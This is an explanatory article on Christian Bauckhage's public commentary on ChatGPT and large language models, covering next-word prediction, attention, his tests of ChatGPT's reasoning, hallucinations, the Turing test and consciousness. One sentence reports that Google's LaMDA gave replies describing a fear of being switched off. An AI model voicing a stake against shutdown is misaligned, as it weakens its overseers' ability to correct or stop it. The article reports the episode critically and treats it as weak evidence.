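# Christian Bauckhage's public commentary in Germany on what ChatGPT and large language models can do

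## Who Christian Bauckhage is and how he explains language models

Christian Bauckhage is a professor of computer science at the University of Bonn. Since the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has explained to the German public what such programs can and cannot do. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program with billions of adjustable numbers that learns from very large amounts of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. Bauckhage bases many of his judgements on this definition, including his warning against using ChatGPT as a reference work.

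Bauckhage holds a chair for intelligent learning systems in Bonn. He also co-directs the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence and is lead scientist for machine learning at Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute in nearby Sankt Augustin. According to the Lamarr Institute's profile *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage*, he studied computer science and physics in Bielefeld, received his doctorate there in 2002, and worked at York University in Toronto and Deutsche Telekom's laboratories in Berlin before coming to Bonn in 2008. He currently researches quantum computing and hybrid machine learning, the institute's name for methods that combine learning from data with explicit knowledge and context. The publication list in Fraunhofer IAIS's *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage* ranges from internet memes to pedestrian detection and diseased sugar beet fields. Since about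 2020 it also includes a series of papers on language models that anonymise financial reports or find contradictions in them, so he was working with this technology before the public had heard of it.

### Where he has spoken

Journalists had turned to him for comment before ChatGPT. The Science Media Center, a German service that collects expert comment for the press, lists statements by him in *Prof. Dr. Christian Bauckhage*. Some concern AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, and one concerns AI systems that pick up prejudices. In December 2021, ML2R (2021), a research centre where he was a lead scientist, announced him as a guest on "Beim Pelzig auf der Bank", a programme on the TV channel 3sat. The episode was to cover how AI will change the role of human beings.

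His first long treatment of ChatGPT was a blog series for the Lamarr Institute, which presented it under the title *Talking about ChatGPT* as a closer look at whether the chatbot deserved the hype. He called the posts brief opinion pieces. They came out on five successive Fridays in early 2023, by the dates in the Lamarr Institute's blog overview:

- 27 January: *ChatGPT: An assessment of the polarizing chatbot*
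- 3 February: *ChatGPT: How smart is the hyped chatbot?*
- 10 February: *ChatGPT: Has a chatbot finally achieved self-awareness?*
- 17 February: *ChatGPT: Trying to "Jailbreak" the Chatbot*
- 24 February: *ChatGPT: A chatbot that can write code?*

On the day of the third post, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, the research organisation to which IAIS belongs, released *ChatGPT und Co* (2023), a podcast episode with him that runs for a little over fifteen minutes. According to its published description, the episode explains what is behind ChatGPT, what its current limits are, and what it would take to run good language models in Germany, for which the examples are the European consortium OpenGPT-X and a dedicated AI computing centre. The University of Giessen's reading list for teachers, *Linksammlung zum Thema ChatGPT & Schule*, includes the episode under keywords such as faulty information and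 digital sovereignty.

Two sets of lecture slides contain most of the technical detail. He gave the first lecture, *Was leisten grosse Sprachmodelle und wie funktionieren sie?* ("What can large language models do and how do they work?"), in Cologne on 21 June 2023, according to the file name. The second, *KI in der Verwaltung !?!* ("AI in public administration"), comes from a talk in Bavaria. It is undated but probably from early 2025, since the newest model in it is DeepSeek V3, which he lists under 2025. In January 2025 the Lamarr Institute reported that he had discussed AI and Europe's digital sovereignty at the Academy of International Affairs NRW. The latest of these statements is the University of Bonn's interview *AI is a Must-Have for Anyone Who Wants to Do Top-Level Research* (9 September 2025), in which he speaks for a university-wide think tank on AI.

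### From text to the next word

Bauckhage begins with training. ChatGPT's core, he writes in the first post, is a transformer, a kind of artificial neural network that can learn to generate text. Its developers collect an enormous number of text snippets from the web and from literature databases, and a learning algorithm adapts the network to a single task: predicting the word that comes next in an unfinished sentence or paragraph. (He names the model as GPT-3. Strictly, ChatGPT started on a successor that OpenAI called GPT-3.5.)

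To show what such a prediction looks like he uses a sentence with a hole in it. Somebody comes home, and their blank is waiting at the door and wants to be petted. The missing word is very likely "dog", maybe "cat", and certainly not "goldfish" or "motorcycle". People know this, Bauckhage argues, because they have seen or heard such sentences many times and have somehow learned which words occur together. A language model estimates the same kind of probability from billions of snippets. He insists that this is statistics rather than linguistics, since the model does not work with explicit rules about subjects, verbs or objects. In the third post Bauckhage adds a well-known quip by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of language processing, to the effect that his speech recogniser got better whenever he fired a linguist. (Bauckhage warns that the exact wording is uncertain.)

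The pet sentence makes the task look slightly easier than it is for a GPT-type model. Such a model predicts each word from only the words before it, but the clues in this sentence, the door and the petting, come after the gap. Given only "When I came home, my", the model would have to spread its probability over words such as "wife", "phone" and "neighbour" as well as "dog".

The holiday postcard in his Bavarian slides is closer to what the program really does. A child writes to Mum and Dad that the holiday is great and that there will be a lot to tell, and the text breaks off at "Viele liebe", roughly "lots of love". Bauckhage then goes forward one word at a time:

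1. After "Viele liebe" the next word is very likely "Grüße" (greetings).
2. After "Viele liebe Grüße" several words are likely, among them "Eure", "Euer" and "aus".
3. After "Eure" comes, in all likelihood, a woman's first name. On his card it is Tanja.

"Eure" and "Euer" both mean "your", but German uses "Eure" before a woman's name and "Euer" before a man's. A program that has learned this pattern can therefore choose the correct form without having any rules of grammar. The next word also becomes less certain at each step. At the first step one word has nearly all the probability, at the second a handful share it, and at the third there are hundreds of candidates.

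The model computes P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of word number t given all the words before it. In practice, the units are often pieces of words. The software picks a word from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot produces its whole answer this way, including the parts that read like an argument.

On the slide after the postcard, Bauckhage points out that people don't look in a lexicon or a database to know that "Grüße" comes next. They learn patterns of language over a lifetime, and he concludes that their brains, too, learn a statistical representation of texts. He was more careful in February 2023, when he wrote that "we still don't really know how human brains do this". The comparison helps a lay audience, but the postcard is no evidence for it, because it shows only that people can predict words, not how they do so.

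The last step is fine-tuning, a second, shorter round of training. After the first round, a model continues any text it gets, and it may well follow a question with three more questions. OpenAI trained its model further to hold conversations. For Bauckhage, this changes the style of the answers but not how the model produces them. He writes in the second post that ChatGPT ultimately only uses a language model to produce its answers. In the Bavarian talk, he makes the same point about office software, where further training adapts a general model to a specialized field.

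### Why he calls the knowledge statistical

Bauckhage acknowledges that a model has to learn a good deal about the world to predict words well. In the Bavarian slides, he writes that language models indirectly acquire implicit knowledge about a wide range of topics. He adds that this knowledge is not factual ("nicht faktisch") but "merely" statistical. The quotation marks around "merely" are his.

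His postcard illustrates the difference well, although he does not use it that way. The word "Eure" strongly suggests that a woman's name comes next, but nothing suggests Tanja in particular. The model will print a name anyway, and "Eure Julia" would read just as well. A register of the family's children would either contain the right name or return nothing. The language model has only a probability distribution over names, and any name drawn from it looks equally certain on the page. Hallucinations, which are statements that sound plausible but are false, arise in much this way.

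When nearly all the text on a subject agrees, the most probable continuation is also the true one, so a model will name the capital of France correctly every time. But a statistical model can't guarantee that its answers are true, because the probability of a sentence reflects how well it fits the training text. On rare or disputed matters, or events after the training, a sentence can fit that text well and still be false, with no visible sign of the error.

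From this he draws his practical conclusion. In the Cologne slides of June 2023 he wrote that AI systems which run on such models "should not (yet) be seen as lexicons or improved search engines". By the Bavarian talk the "yet" is gone, and systems like ChatGPT simply are no lexicons or search engines, though he adds in brackets that modern AI search engines exist as well and names Perplexity. The fifth blog post has the same thought in terms of purpose. Critics in the media complained in early 2023 that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers, and Bauckhage replied that it was "just a large language model" that nobody had specifically designed to answer every question reliably. (His own tests of ChatGPT turned up such errors too.)

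He also tells the Bavarian audience that large models show astonishing abilities if users prompt them in a way that takes account of the data they were trained on. In his examples, he pastes a passage from a financial report into the prompt and has the model extract figures or find a contradiction. The facts are then in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to supply them from its training.

### Attention

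In the first blog post, Bauckhage promised the technical details behind transformers, and the Cologne slides contain them. He explains that a team mainly from Google developed the transformer in 2017, originally to translate text. Older language networks, called recurrent networks, read a sentence one word at a time and have trouble connecting words that are far apart. In a transformer, every position has access to the entire input at once. The computations also run easily in parallel, which makes training on enormous amounts of text practical.

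The component that does this is attention, which weighs how much each word should draw on every other word. The network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the word's position. From the vector xᵢ of word i it then computes three new ones by multiplying xᵢ with three matrices whose entries it has learned in training:

- a query qᵢ, which stands for what word i is looking for,
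- a key kᵢ, which stands for what word i has to offer to others,
- a value vᵢ, the content that word i passes on.

The names come from databases, where a query goes in, the system finds the matching key and hands back the value stored under it. In a database a key matches or it doesn't. In a transformer every key matches to some degree, and the degree is the inner product qᵢ · kⱼ: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The weight of word j for word i is

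aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, which makes all weights positive and lets them add up to 1. The output for word i is the weighted sum of the values:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

An example, with numbers that are not from Bauckhage's slides, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the query is q = (1, 1), three words have the keys (2, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and d = 2. The inner products are 4, 1 and 0. Dividing them by √2 gives about 2.83, 0.71 and 0. The exponentials of these numbers are about 16.9, 2.0 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. If the words' values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is about (0.90, 0.15), which is close to the first word's value.

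Bauckhage says only that the divisor √d is there "for numerics". Without it, the weights in the example would be 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The inner products grow much larger when vectors have a hundred or more entries, so without the divisor one word would get practically all the weight and the network would almost stop learning from the others.

A transformer runs several of these attention heads side by side, joins their outputs, multiplies them by another matrix and passes the result to the next layer. In the part that generates text, the mask shown on the slide lets each word draw only on earlier words, though in standard implementations a word may also draw on itself. GPT models consist only of this text-generating part. After the last layer, a softmax turns the final vector into probabilities for the next word. In the postcard example, the network can combine the feminine form "Eure" with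 the "Mama" and "Papa" at the top of the card, some twenty words earlier, and predict that a daughter's first name comes next.

After this explanation, Bauckhage tells his audience not to be too impressed by the design as science. The attention mechanism is plausible, he writes, "but the whole combined architecture is a scientific mess". He asks why it needs all the normalisation layers, why there are feed-forward layers between the attention steps, and why the blocks are stacked at all. He also lists tricks of the trade such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. Earlier in the lecture he gave engineering reasons for some of these parts, for instance that normalisation keeps the numbers stable, but no theory leads from those reasons to this particular design. He concedes that one cannot argue with the practical results. His own explanation is limited too, because the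 two formulas specify exactly what one attention head computes but do not explain why a tall stack of them writes good German.

### What next-word prediction leaves out

Bauckhage's account fits GPT-3 very well and the first ChatGPT fairly well. For the models of 2025 and 2026, it covers the first stage of training and how they generate text, but not a second kind of training that now accounts for much of what they can do.

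In the first stage, the developers train the model to imitate existing text, most of it written by people, by maximising log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over all positions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text y and a grader gives that text a reward r(y). The algorithm now maximises the expected reward by making word sequences with a high reward more probable. OpenAI already used a version of this to fine-tune ChatGPT. People ranked sample answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the reward.

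From late 2024, developers applied the method on a large scale to tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The resulting models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer, and training strengthens the kinds of steps that tend to lead to a correct result. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Research on generative AI* lists such models among the institute's topics and describes them as breaking a complex task into understandable sub-steps, then solving it step by step.

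Tool use works similarly. The model writes a search query or a few lines of code, the surrounding software runs it and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. As early as February 2023, Bauckhage recommended an idea by Stephen Wolfram, the maker of the calculation service Wolfram Alpha, for connecting language models to knowledge-driven inference machines. Four months later, he told his Cologne audience that ChatGPT and Wolfram Alpha were now connected.

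A reasoning model still produces one word after another from a probability distribution, so the postcard is still a correct picture of its output. But the probabilities no longer estimate only how a typical text would continue, and a rare but correct step can be more probable than a common mistake. In the Bavarian talk, Bauckhage says that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, is much better than ChatGPT, yet on the same slides he defines language models only by their training to predict "which word comes when". His listeners could hardly have learned from that definition why o3 was better.

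His description of the knowledge as statistical needs a smaller correction. It fits the model's own memory, but an answer based on a search draws on documents a reader can open and check. His warning also applies to the newest models when the system runs no search and no grader could have checked the answer in training, as with the name on the postcard.

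## What he found when he tested ChatGPT's reasoning and facts

Bauckhage began trying out ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and described the results in his blog series. He called these conversations "playful interactions driven by curiosity" rather than rigorous experiments. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, and he put most of his questions to it only once or twice, so his tests show what it could get right or wrong, but not how often it did.

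### Esperanto and a word analogy

Bauckhage first tested translation. He knew that transformers could translate between languages such as English and French, and wondered how well ChatGPT could translate into Esperanto. It produced something like a dictionary entry about the language, then repeated his English sentence, translated it and explained the translation. As far as he could tell, all of this was correct, and he was amazed.

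He also noticed how much ChatGPT wrote. If asked about Esperanto, most people he knows would only say that they have heard of it, but ChatGPT seemed to him like an overeager student. Bauckhage suspected that encyclopedias and textbooks made up much of its training data. He considered the long answers a weakness because of what he found in the next test.

The developers of GPT-3 had tested their model on analogy questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, so Bauckhage made up an analogy involving a mouse, an elephant and the word "big". ChatGPT answered "tiny". He accepted this, although he thought "small" would have been better, since "tiny" means very small and its counterpart is "huge". He objected to ChatGPT's justification, which described the mouse as small next to the elephant but then gave "tiny" as the opposite of "big" and denied that "small" was.

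Bauckhage concluded that language models can write very readable text without necessarily understanding what it means. The example supports the slightly narrower conclusion that ChatGPT explained its answer badly. ChatGPT wrote the justification after the answer, one word at a time like all its text, so the justification doesn't record how the model arrived at "tiny" and doesn't alone show how good that process was.

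### The trophy that does not fit in the bag

For a "meaner" test, Bauckhage rebuilt from memory an example from a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. ChatGPT had to work out why a trophy did not fit in a bag. Its first answer was short and correct. He then described the same situation in a deliberately twisted way, and the answer was "not even close to correct". When he asked again, ChatGPT invented a story around the trophy but did not solve the problem.

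A few days later he repeated the test with simpler wording. ChatGPT again got the first question right and the second wrong. After a hint it identified the problem, so he then tested whether it knew that it had just learned something. ChatGPT ended its long reply by claiming that the trophy and the bag were both too small.

The example is older than Hinton's lecture and comes from the computer scientist Hector Levesque. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces his proposal for a new test of machine understanding from 2010 onwards. In Levesque's version, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too large. Here "it" means the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in his 1972 doctoral thesis.

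Researchers thought that a program would need knowledge of the world to answer such questions, because Levesque's rules were meant to exclude the easier ways:

- Grammar can't decide, because the two sentences have the same structure.
- The meaning of single words can't decide either. Levesque ruled out a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant.
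- Nor should it help to know which words often occur together. A racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast is too easy, because "racecar" and "fast" are frequent neighbours.

The answer then depends only on knowing that an object fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container. A crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one sentence of each pair and wrong for the other. Because the test uses one of the two at random, the rule scores 50%, the same as guessing.

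At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than that. By November 2019, a transformer had reached 90.1% accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences, and Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped create the original test, concluded that success on it does not amount to common sense. ChatGPT's correct first answer to Bauckhage in 2023 was therefore no surprise. The trophy sentence may well have been in its training data, too. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a count that found 58.2% of the Winograd sentences in RedPajama, an open collection of training text.

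His twisted version was the more informative question, and Gevers and colleagues ran a similar test on a large scale. They took the 1,267 validation sentences of WinoGrande, a larger successor to Levesque's test in which the model fills a gap in each sentence, and reworded nearly all of them so that the gap came last. All ten models they compared did worse. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 78% to 70%, and OPT with 66 billion fell from 69% to 58%. According to their analysis, memorised test sentences explained little of the drop. But the rewording also changed the scoring, from the probability of the words after the gap to the probability of the words in it, and this may explain part of the drop. The models are also old now.

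Bauckhage admitted that nobody would phrase the question his way in everyday conversation. He did not try it on people, some of whom might also have gotten it wrong.

### The quantum program that fooled him

The third post turned to consciousness, and by the Lamarr Institute's overview the fourth, "Trying to 'Jailbreak' the Chatbot", takes up the same question. In the fifth, Bauckhage returned to ChatGPT's errors with one of his earliest conversations, from December 2022. He had asked it to draw a quantum circuit that computes the logical AND of two qubits. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. ChatGPT could not draw at the time and gave him what read like the caption of a diagram. (He guessed that it could produce pictures if somebody coupled it with an image generator such as DALL-E 2. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023.)

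Then he asked for the code in Qiskit, IBM's library for quantum programs. The result looked to him as if a human expert had written it. His Cologne slides contain the full program, which does the following:

1. It creates two qubits. In Qiskit they start at 0.
2. Under a comment that promises to initialise both qubits to 0, it applies an X gate to each. An X gate flips a qubit, so both are now 1.
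3. It applies a controlled-NOT, which flips the first qubit if the second is 1. The second is 1, so the first goes back to 0.
4. It measures the first qubit. The result is always 0.

The program only processes the pair 1 and 1, for which AND should give 1. Users cannot enter other values.

Deleting the two X gates and letting the user choose the inputs a and b does not repair it:

| a (first qubit) | b (second qubit) | a AND b | First qubit after the controlled-NOT |
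|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is "exclusive or", which is 1 when the inputs differ, and it agrees with AND only in the first row.

No circuit of ordinary quantum gates can compute a AND b with only two qubits. Such gates are reversible, so the outputs must determine the inputs. If the first qubit ends up holding a AND b, it is 0 for three of the four input pairs, and the second qubit's two values are too few to distinguish those three. A correct circuit therefore has a third qubit c that starts at 0, and a Toffoli gate, which turns (a, b, c) into (a, b, c ⊕ ab). This flips c exactly when a and b are both 1, so c ends up as a AND b. In Qiskit, this takes one line, `circuit.ccx(q[0], q[1], q[2])`, and a measurement of the third qubit.

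Bauckhage regularly writes Qiskit code himself, yet he believed the answer for two weeks. He saw the mistake only when he copied the program onto slides for a talk and reread it carefully. Running the program might not have revealed the mistake, because it produces no error message and prints 0, a possible value for AND. He would have had to test it on inputs for which he knew the right result.

### A correct proof, and real work with GPT-4

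In April 2023 Bauckhage gave ChatGPT a homework problem from the same field. He typed in the matrix

R = [ cos θ/2, −sin θ/2 ; sin θ/2, cos θ/2 ]

where the semicolon starts the second row, and asked for a proof that it is unitary. A matrix is unitary if R†R = RR† = I. Here I is the identity matrix, and R† is R with rows and columns swapped and every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. ChatGPT noted that R is real, so that R† is just the transpose, and multiplied the matrices out in both orders. The diagonal entries are cos² θ/2 + sin² θ/2 = 1 and the others cancel to 0. The proof was right. Its only flaws were what Bauckhage called minute syntax errors in LaTeX, the typesetting language, such as a single backslash where a new matrix row needs two.

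One failure and one success four months apart are not enough to show that ChatGPT had improved, even though OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March. The homework may have been easier, since it only requires a standard recipe, whereas the AND question requires noticing that two qubits are not enough.

The Cologne slides also describe a test closer to his own work, the analysis of financial reports. The prompt held one worked example, in which a sentence names two years and then two amounts "respectively", followed by a long new passage. GPT-4 matched each amount in the passage to the correct year. Bauckhage reports that in extensive tests it seemed to do better than small transformers trained specifically on financial documents, the kind of model his group had been developing. He gives no figures, but the comparison with specialised models makes this stronger evidence than the blog tests.

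### Which errors he excuses

In the first post, Bauckhage does not blame ChatGPT for getting facts wrong, since people also often don't know answers that nobody taught them. He does criticise it for contradicting itself, which an intelligent person or program would notice and avoid. He expected the next generation of the technology to be much better at avoiding this.

The distinction is justified because readers need outside knowledge to spot a factual error but can find a contradiction in the text itself. Contradictions can still be easy to miss, and Bauckhage overlooked one for two weeks in the quantum program, where a comment gives the result as 0 but the code produces 1.

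His excuse for factual errors is weaker, because a person who doesn't know an answer can say so. How developers train and grade a language model partly determines whether it will do the same. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p expects p points from guessing, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses k points instead, guessing improves the expected score only when p − (1 − p)k > 0, or p > k/(1 + k). With k = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The developers choose the grading, so they are partly responsible when a model sounds confident in a wrong answer.

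### The remedy he expected

In February 2023, Bauckhage wrote that systems like ChatGPT would very likely become reliable, because experts found it "rather obvious" how to overcome their limits at the time. In June he told the Cologne audience that the wrong answers were "technically" no problem at all. Both times he referred to Wolfram's January 2023 post, *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*.

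Wolfram had also collected wrong answers from ChatGPT. It got the distance between Chicago and Tokyo and the value of 3 to the power of 73 wrong, and largely made up livestock figures for Turkey. He argued that questions like the one about distance need an actual calculation, so learning from similar examples is not enough. His service Wolfram Alpha translates a question into a formal language and computes the result from stored data. When he pasted Wolfram Alpha's figure for the distance into the chat, ChatGPT accepted the correction.

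In March 2023, *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (Wolfram, 2023) announced a plugin that let ChatGPT query Wolfram Alpha and work the results into its text. ChatGPT now gave the correct distance and livestock figures. Wolfram was promoting his own product, but he also described what still went wrong. ChatGPT did not always recognise that the plugin could help, and in one conversation it first got a result for the wrong meaning of “Mercury”. He advised users to check what ChatGPT had sent and what had come back. OpenAI later dropped plugins, but models that search the web and run code still rely on outside tools in the same way.

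Bauckhage was right that this route existed and would work for facts one can look up or calculate, but "no problem at all" was too strong. Wolfram wrote that many things of human interest have no formal representation, and that ChatGPT has to handle these without help. The trophy is a modest example. One can formalise its geometry, but the hard part was recognising the situation behind an awkward sentence, and the model has to do that before it can send a sensible query.

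Bauckhage's institute works on a related remedy, hybrid machine learning, which builds explicit knowledge into the training. He expects the resulting systems to be more robust, easier to explain and less dependent on large amounts of training data, so that smaller companies and public institutions could build them too. He made this case on the institute's blog, using ChatGPT's mistakes to argue for its research, so he was not a neutral judge of the remedy. Wolfram's plugin works differently, because although OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognise when to call it, the knowledge stays outside the model and reaches it only while it answers. The plugin's success supports combining statistics with explicit knowledge, but it does not yet show that models can be trained on less data, as Bauckhage hopes. The leading language models still learn from enormous amounts of it.

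Other German researchers share the general idea. Andreas Hotho, a professor of data science in Würzburg, told Müller in *A New Phase, Not a Full Circle* that hybrid AI is a new phase rather than a return to the past.

### Proofs and car washes in 2026

The models' mathematical ability has changed most since his tests, partly because of the growth of reinforcement learning. At the Science Media Center's August press briefing *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group in Tübingen, said that reinforcement learning makes models very good problem solvers.

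The other reason is software that checks the result, such as Lean. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or theorems it has already checked. In the homework proof, the step from cos² + sin² to 1 would have to rest on a theorem in Lean's library. Lean would have rejected the claim that the quantum program computes AND, because the claim is false when a = b = 1. In 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and Lean checked several of the proofs.

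This is close to the combination Bauckhage recommended, in which a statistical model proposes and a formal system verifies. It also goes beyond what Wolfram expected. He had written that machine learning is the wrong method wherever a result must be flawless, but here the language model finds the proof and the checker only accepts or rejects it. Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the intended one, so people still need to read the statement. In November 2025, Universität des Saarlandes' press release *Why does AI struggle with logical thinking?* (2025) still described AI systems as lacking the ability to think logically. The proofs of 2026 have made that judgement outdated, but AI systems still make the surprisingly simple mistakes that the press release described as persisting after extensive training.

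In one of them, which became famous in February 2026, somebody wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and has to decide whether to walk or drive. Four chat assistants recommended walking, and in a follow-up with 53 models only five were right every time. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why by varying the distance and measuring how strongly each of seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" when it had to answer without intermediate steps. Six of the seven did not switch to "drive" until the distance was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to have the car there pushed them towards driving, but at short distances the association between nearby places and walking had a stronger effect.

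Li and colleagues also revived Levesque's idea of twin questions. They wrote 100 pairs that differ by a tiny edit, so that a hidden requirement applies in one version and not in the other. Somebody who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, can walk. For each model they computed

S = p_A − p_R

where p_A is how often it chooses the cautious action (here, driving) when the requirement applies, and p_R how often it does so when the requirement is gone. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always says "drive" scores 0.

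| | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The best model matched the human raters, though their score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were also used to select the questions. That is far beyond the ChatGPT of early 2023, and developers have released stronger models since. Bauckhage's forecast of a much better next generation was correct in this broad sense, although Li and colleagues measured consistency across two questions rather than contradictions within one answer. The remaining errors resemble the ones he found. A prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on an earlier set of questions did not help it tell the twins apart. Similarly, his hint about the trophy produced the right answer, but ChatGPT soon afterwards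 said both objects were too small.

### Trust

Bauckhage called the public's trust in wrong answers "a whole different story" from the technical problem. If ChatGPT could mislead him in his own field, he rather doubted that students would notice its errors in their homework, or hobby investors in financial advice. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he had seen many YouTube videos in which people repeated what "the AI" had told them without seeming to question it.

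Better models do not automatically solve this. People soon learn to check a program that gets one answer in five wrong, but hardly anyone will keep checking one that gets one in 500 wrong, so they are more likely to miss the mistakes it does make. Web search helps only readers who open the sources, because a linked source may not support the sentence above it. In July 2025 Vera Schmitt of TU Berlin still advised against using chatbots to check facts, according to XplaiNLP's *Interview with BR*, because they are designed to generate probable text, not to verify it. Bauckhage gave the same reason in 2023.

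At the press briefing in August 2026, Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, listed hallucinations among the safety problems of language models. She said that safety depends on who uses a model and for what. She said she could train a model that helped with her daily work, but asked whether it would also be safe for a child.

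## His answers on intelligence, consciousness and hype

Bauckhage concluded his second blog post by saying that ChatGPT was amazing, because people can talk to it as they would to other people, but "not yet very intelligent". He applied two standards. The first was the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Under this test, a machine counts as intelligent if nobody can tell its side of a text conversation from a person's. Bauckhage thought ChatGPT could have such conversations and therefore passed. The second standard was whether a system knows how the world works, which the ability to converse does not show.

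### The Turing test under controlled conditions

Bauckhage had not run a Turing test, because he already knew he was writing to a program, which the judge in Turing's test has to find out. ChatGPT in early 2023 would have failed the test quickly because it told anyone who asked that it was a computer program, as Bauckhage himself noticed a week later.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a proper test and published it in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was human. The judges were students and paid online participants. The researchers gave some models a persona prompt, an instruction to play a shy young person who knows internet slang. If judges could not tell the difference, they would pick the program as the human half the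 time.

| Program | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human far more often than the real person was. Bauckhage was therefore right that language models can pass the Turing test, but he was two years early, and his claim holds only for models told to act human.

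The result for ELIZA supports his second standard. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, mostly turns the user's sentences into questions and has no knowledge of the world. If it can pass for human in almost a quarter of these five-minute conversations, passing is weak evidence of understanding. A longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass, but it would still measure how well a program imitates people.

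### Looking for a self

The third post asks whether ChatGPT is conscious. Bauckhage begins with the disclaimer that, as a computer scientist, he is "not really qualified" to say what consciousness is or where it comes from. He thought it would still be fun to look for signs of a self, and he tried several approaches:

- He asked ChatGPT about itself. It used phrases such as "I am" but insisted that it was a program and not a person.
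- He asked about its self and its feelings, and it denied having any.
- He switched to the vocabulary of computer science and asked about its internal state. ChatGPT agreed that it had one, which reflected what the two had said so far, but again denied feelings and consciousness.
- He asked it to tell him something about itself that had nothing to do with their conversation. The answers became repetitive.

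After one or two more attempts, he declared defeat.

ChatGPT's remark about its internal state shows how little can be learned from such answers. The program does have access to the earlier conversation, because it is part of the input. But a model trained on text about chatbots can describe this correctly without observing anything in itself.

Bauckhage suspected that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to recognise questions about its self and to answer them disarmingly. He guessed that the company wanted to avoid a controversy like the one in the summer of 2022 over LaMDA, a Google language model. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient and published conversations in which its replies described a fear of being switched off. Google rejected his claim and later dismissed him.

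Bauckhage acknowledges that he is speculating about OpenAI's motive, but developers do decide how their models answer this question. In June 2025 Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that the company wanted its models to acknowledge that the question is complex, but admitted that they often just said no.

If OpenAI trained the denials, they are no evidence in either direction. Let C stand for "the system is conscious" and D for "it denies being conscious". Bayes' rule gives

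P(C | D) / P(not C | D) = [P(D | C) / P(D | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

A model that has learned to deny consciousness will do so whether or not it is conscious. Both probabilities in the first bracket on the right are therefore close to 1, and the conversation leaves the odds unchanged. Bauckhage reaches the same result without the formula. He writes that he can't conclude from the conversation that ChatGPT is conscious, or that it isn't, since it might be conscious and deny it to avoid worrying him.

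### From "settles nothing" to "just is not"

He also explains why people believe in such minds anyway. Humans are social animals, and their brains are so good at recognising other people that they also see them where there are none, for example as faces on burnt toast. Language models learn from huge amounts of text written by people, so their conversations unsurprisingly feel human. He concludes that the models "technically mimic human consciousness" without being conscious, and that nobody will ever get ChatGPT to reveal itself as a conscious entity because it "just is not" one.

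This explains well why Lemoine's conversations were weak evidence. LaMDA had been trained on countless texts in which somebody is afraid of dying, including science fiction about computers, and could produce such a passage with or without an inner life. But the argument only removes a reason for believing that the machine has a mind. To reach "just is not", Bauckhage needs another premise, such as that no program of this kind can be conscious, and he doesn't argue for one. A few sentences earlier, he had called the point at which consciousness emerges a "big open question".

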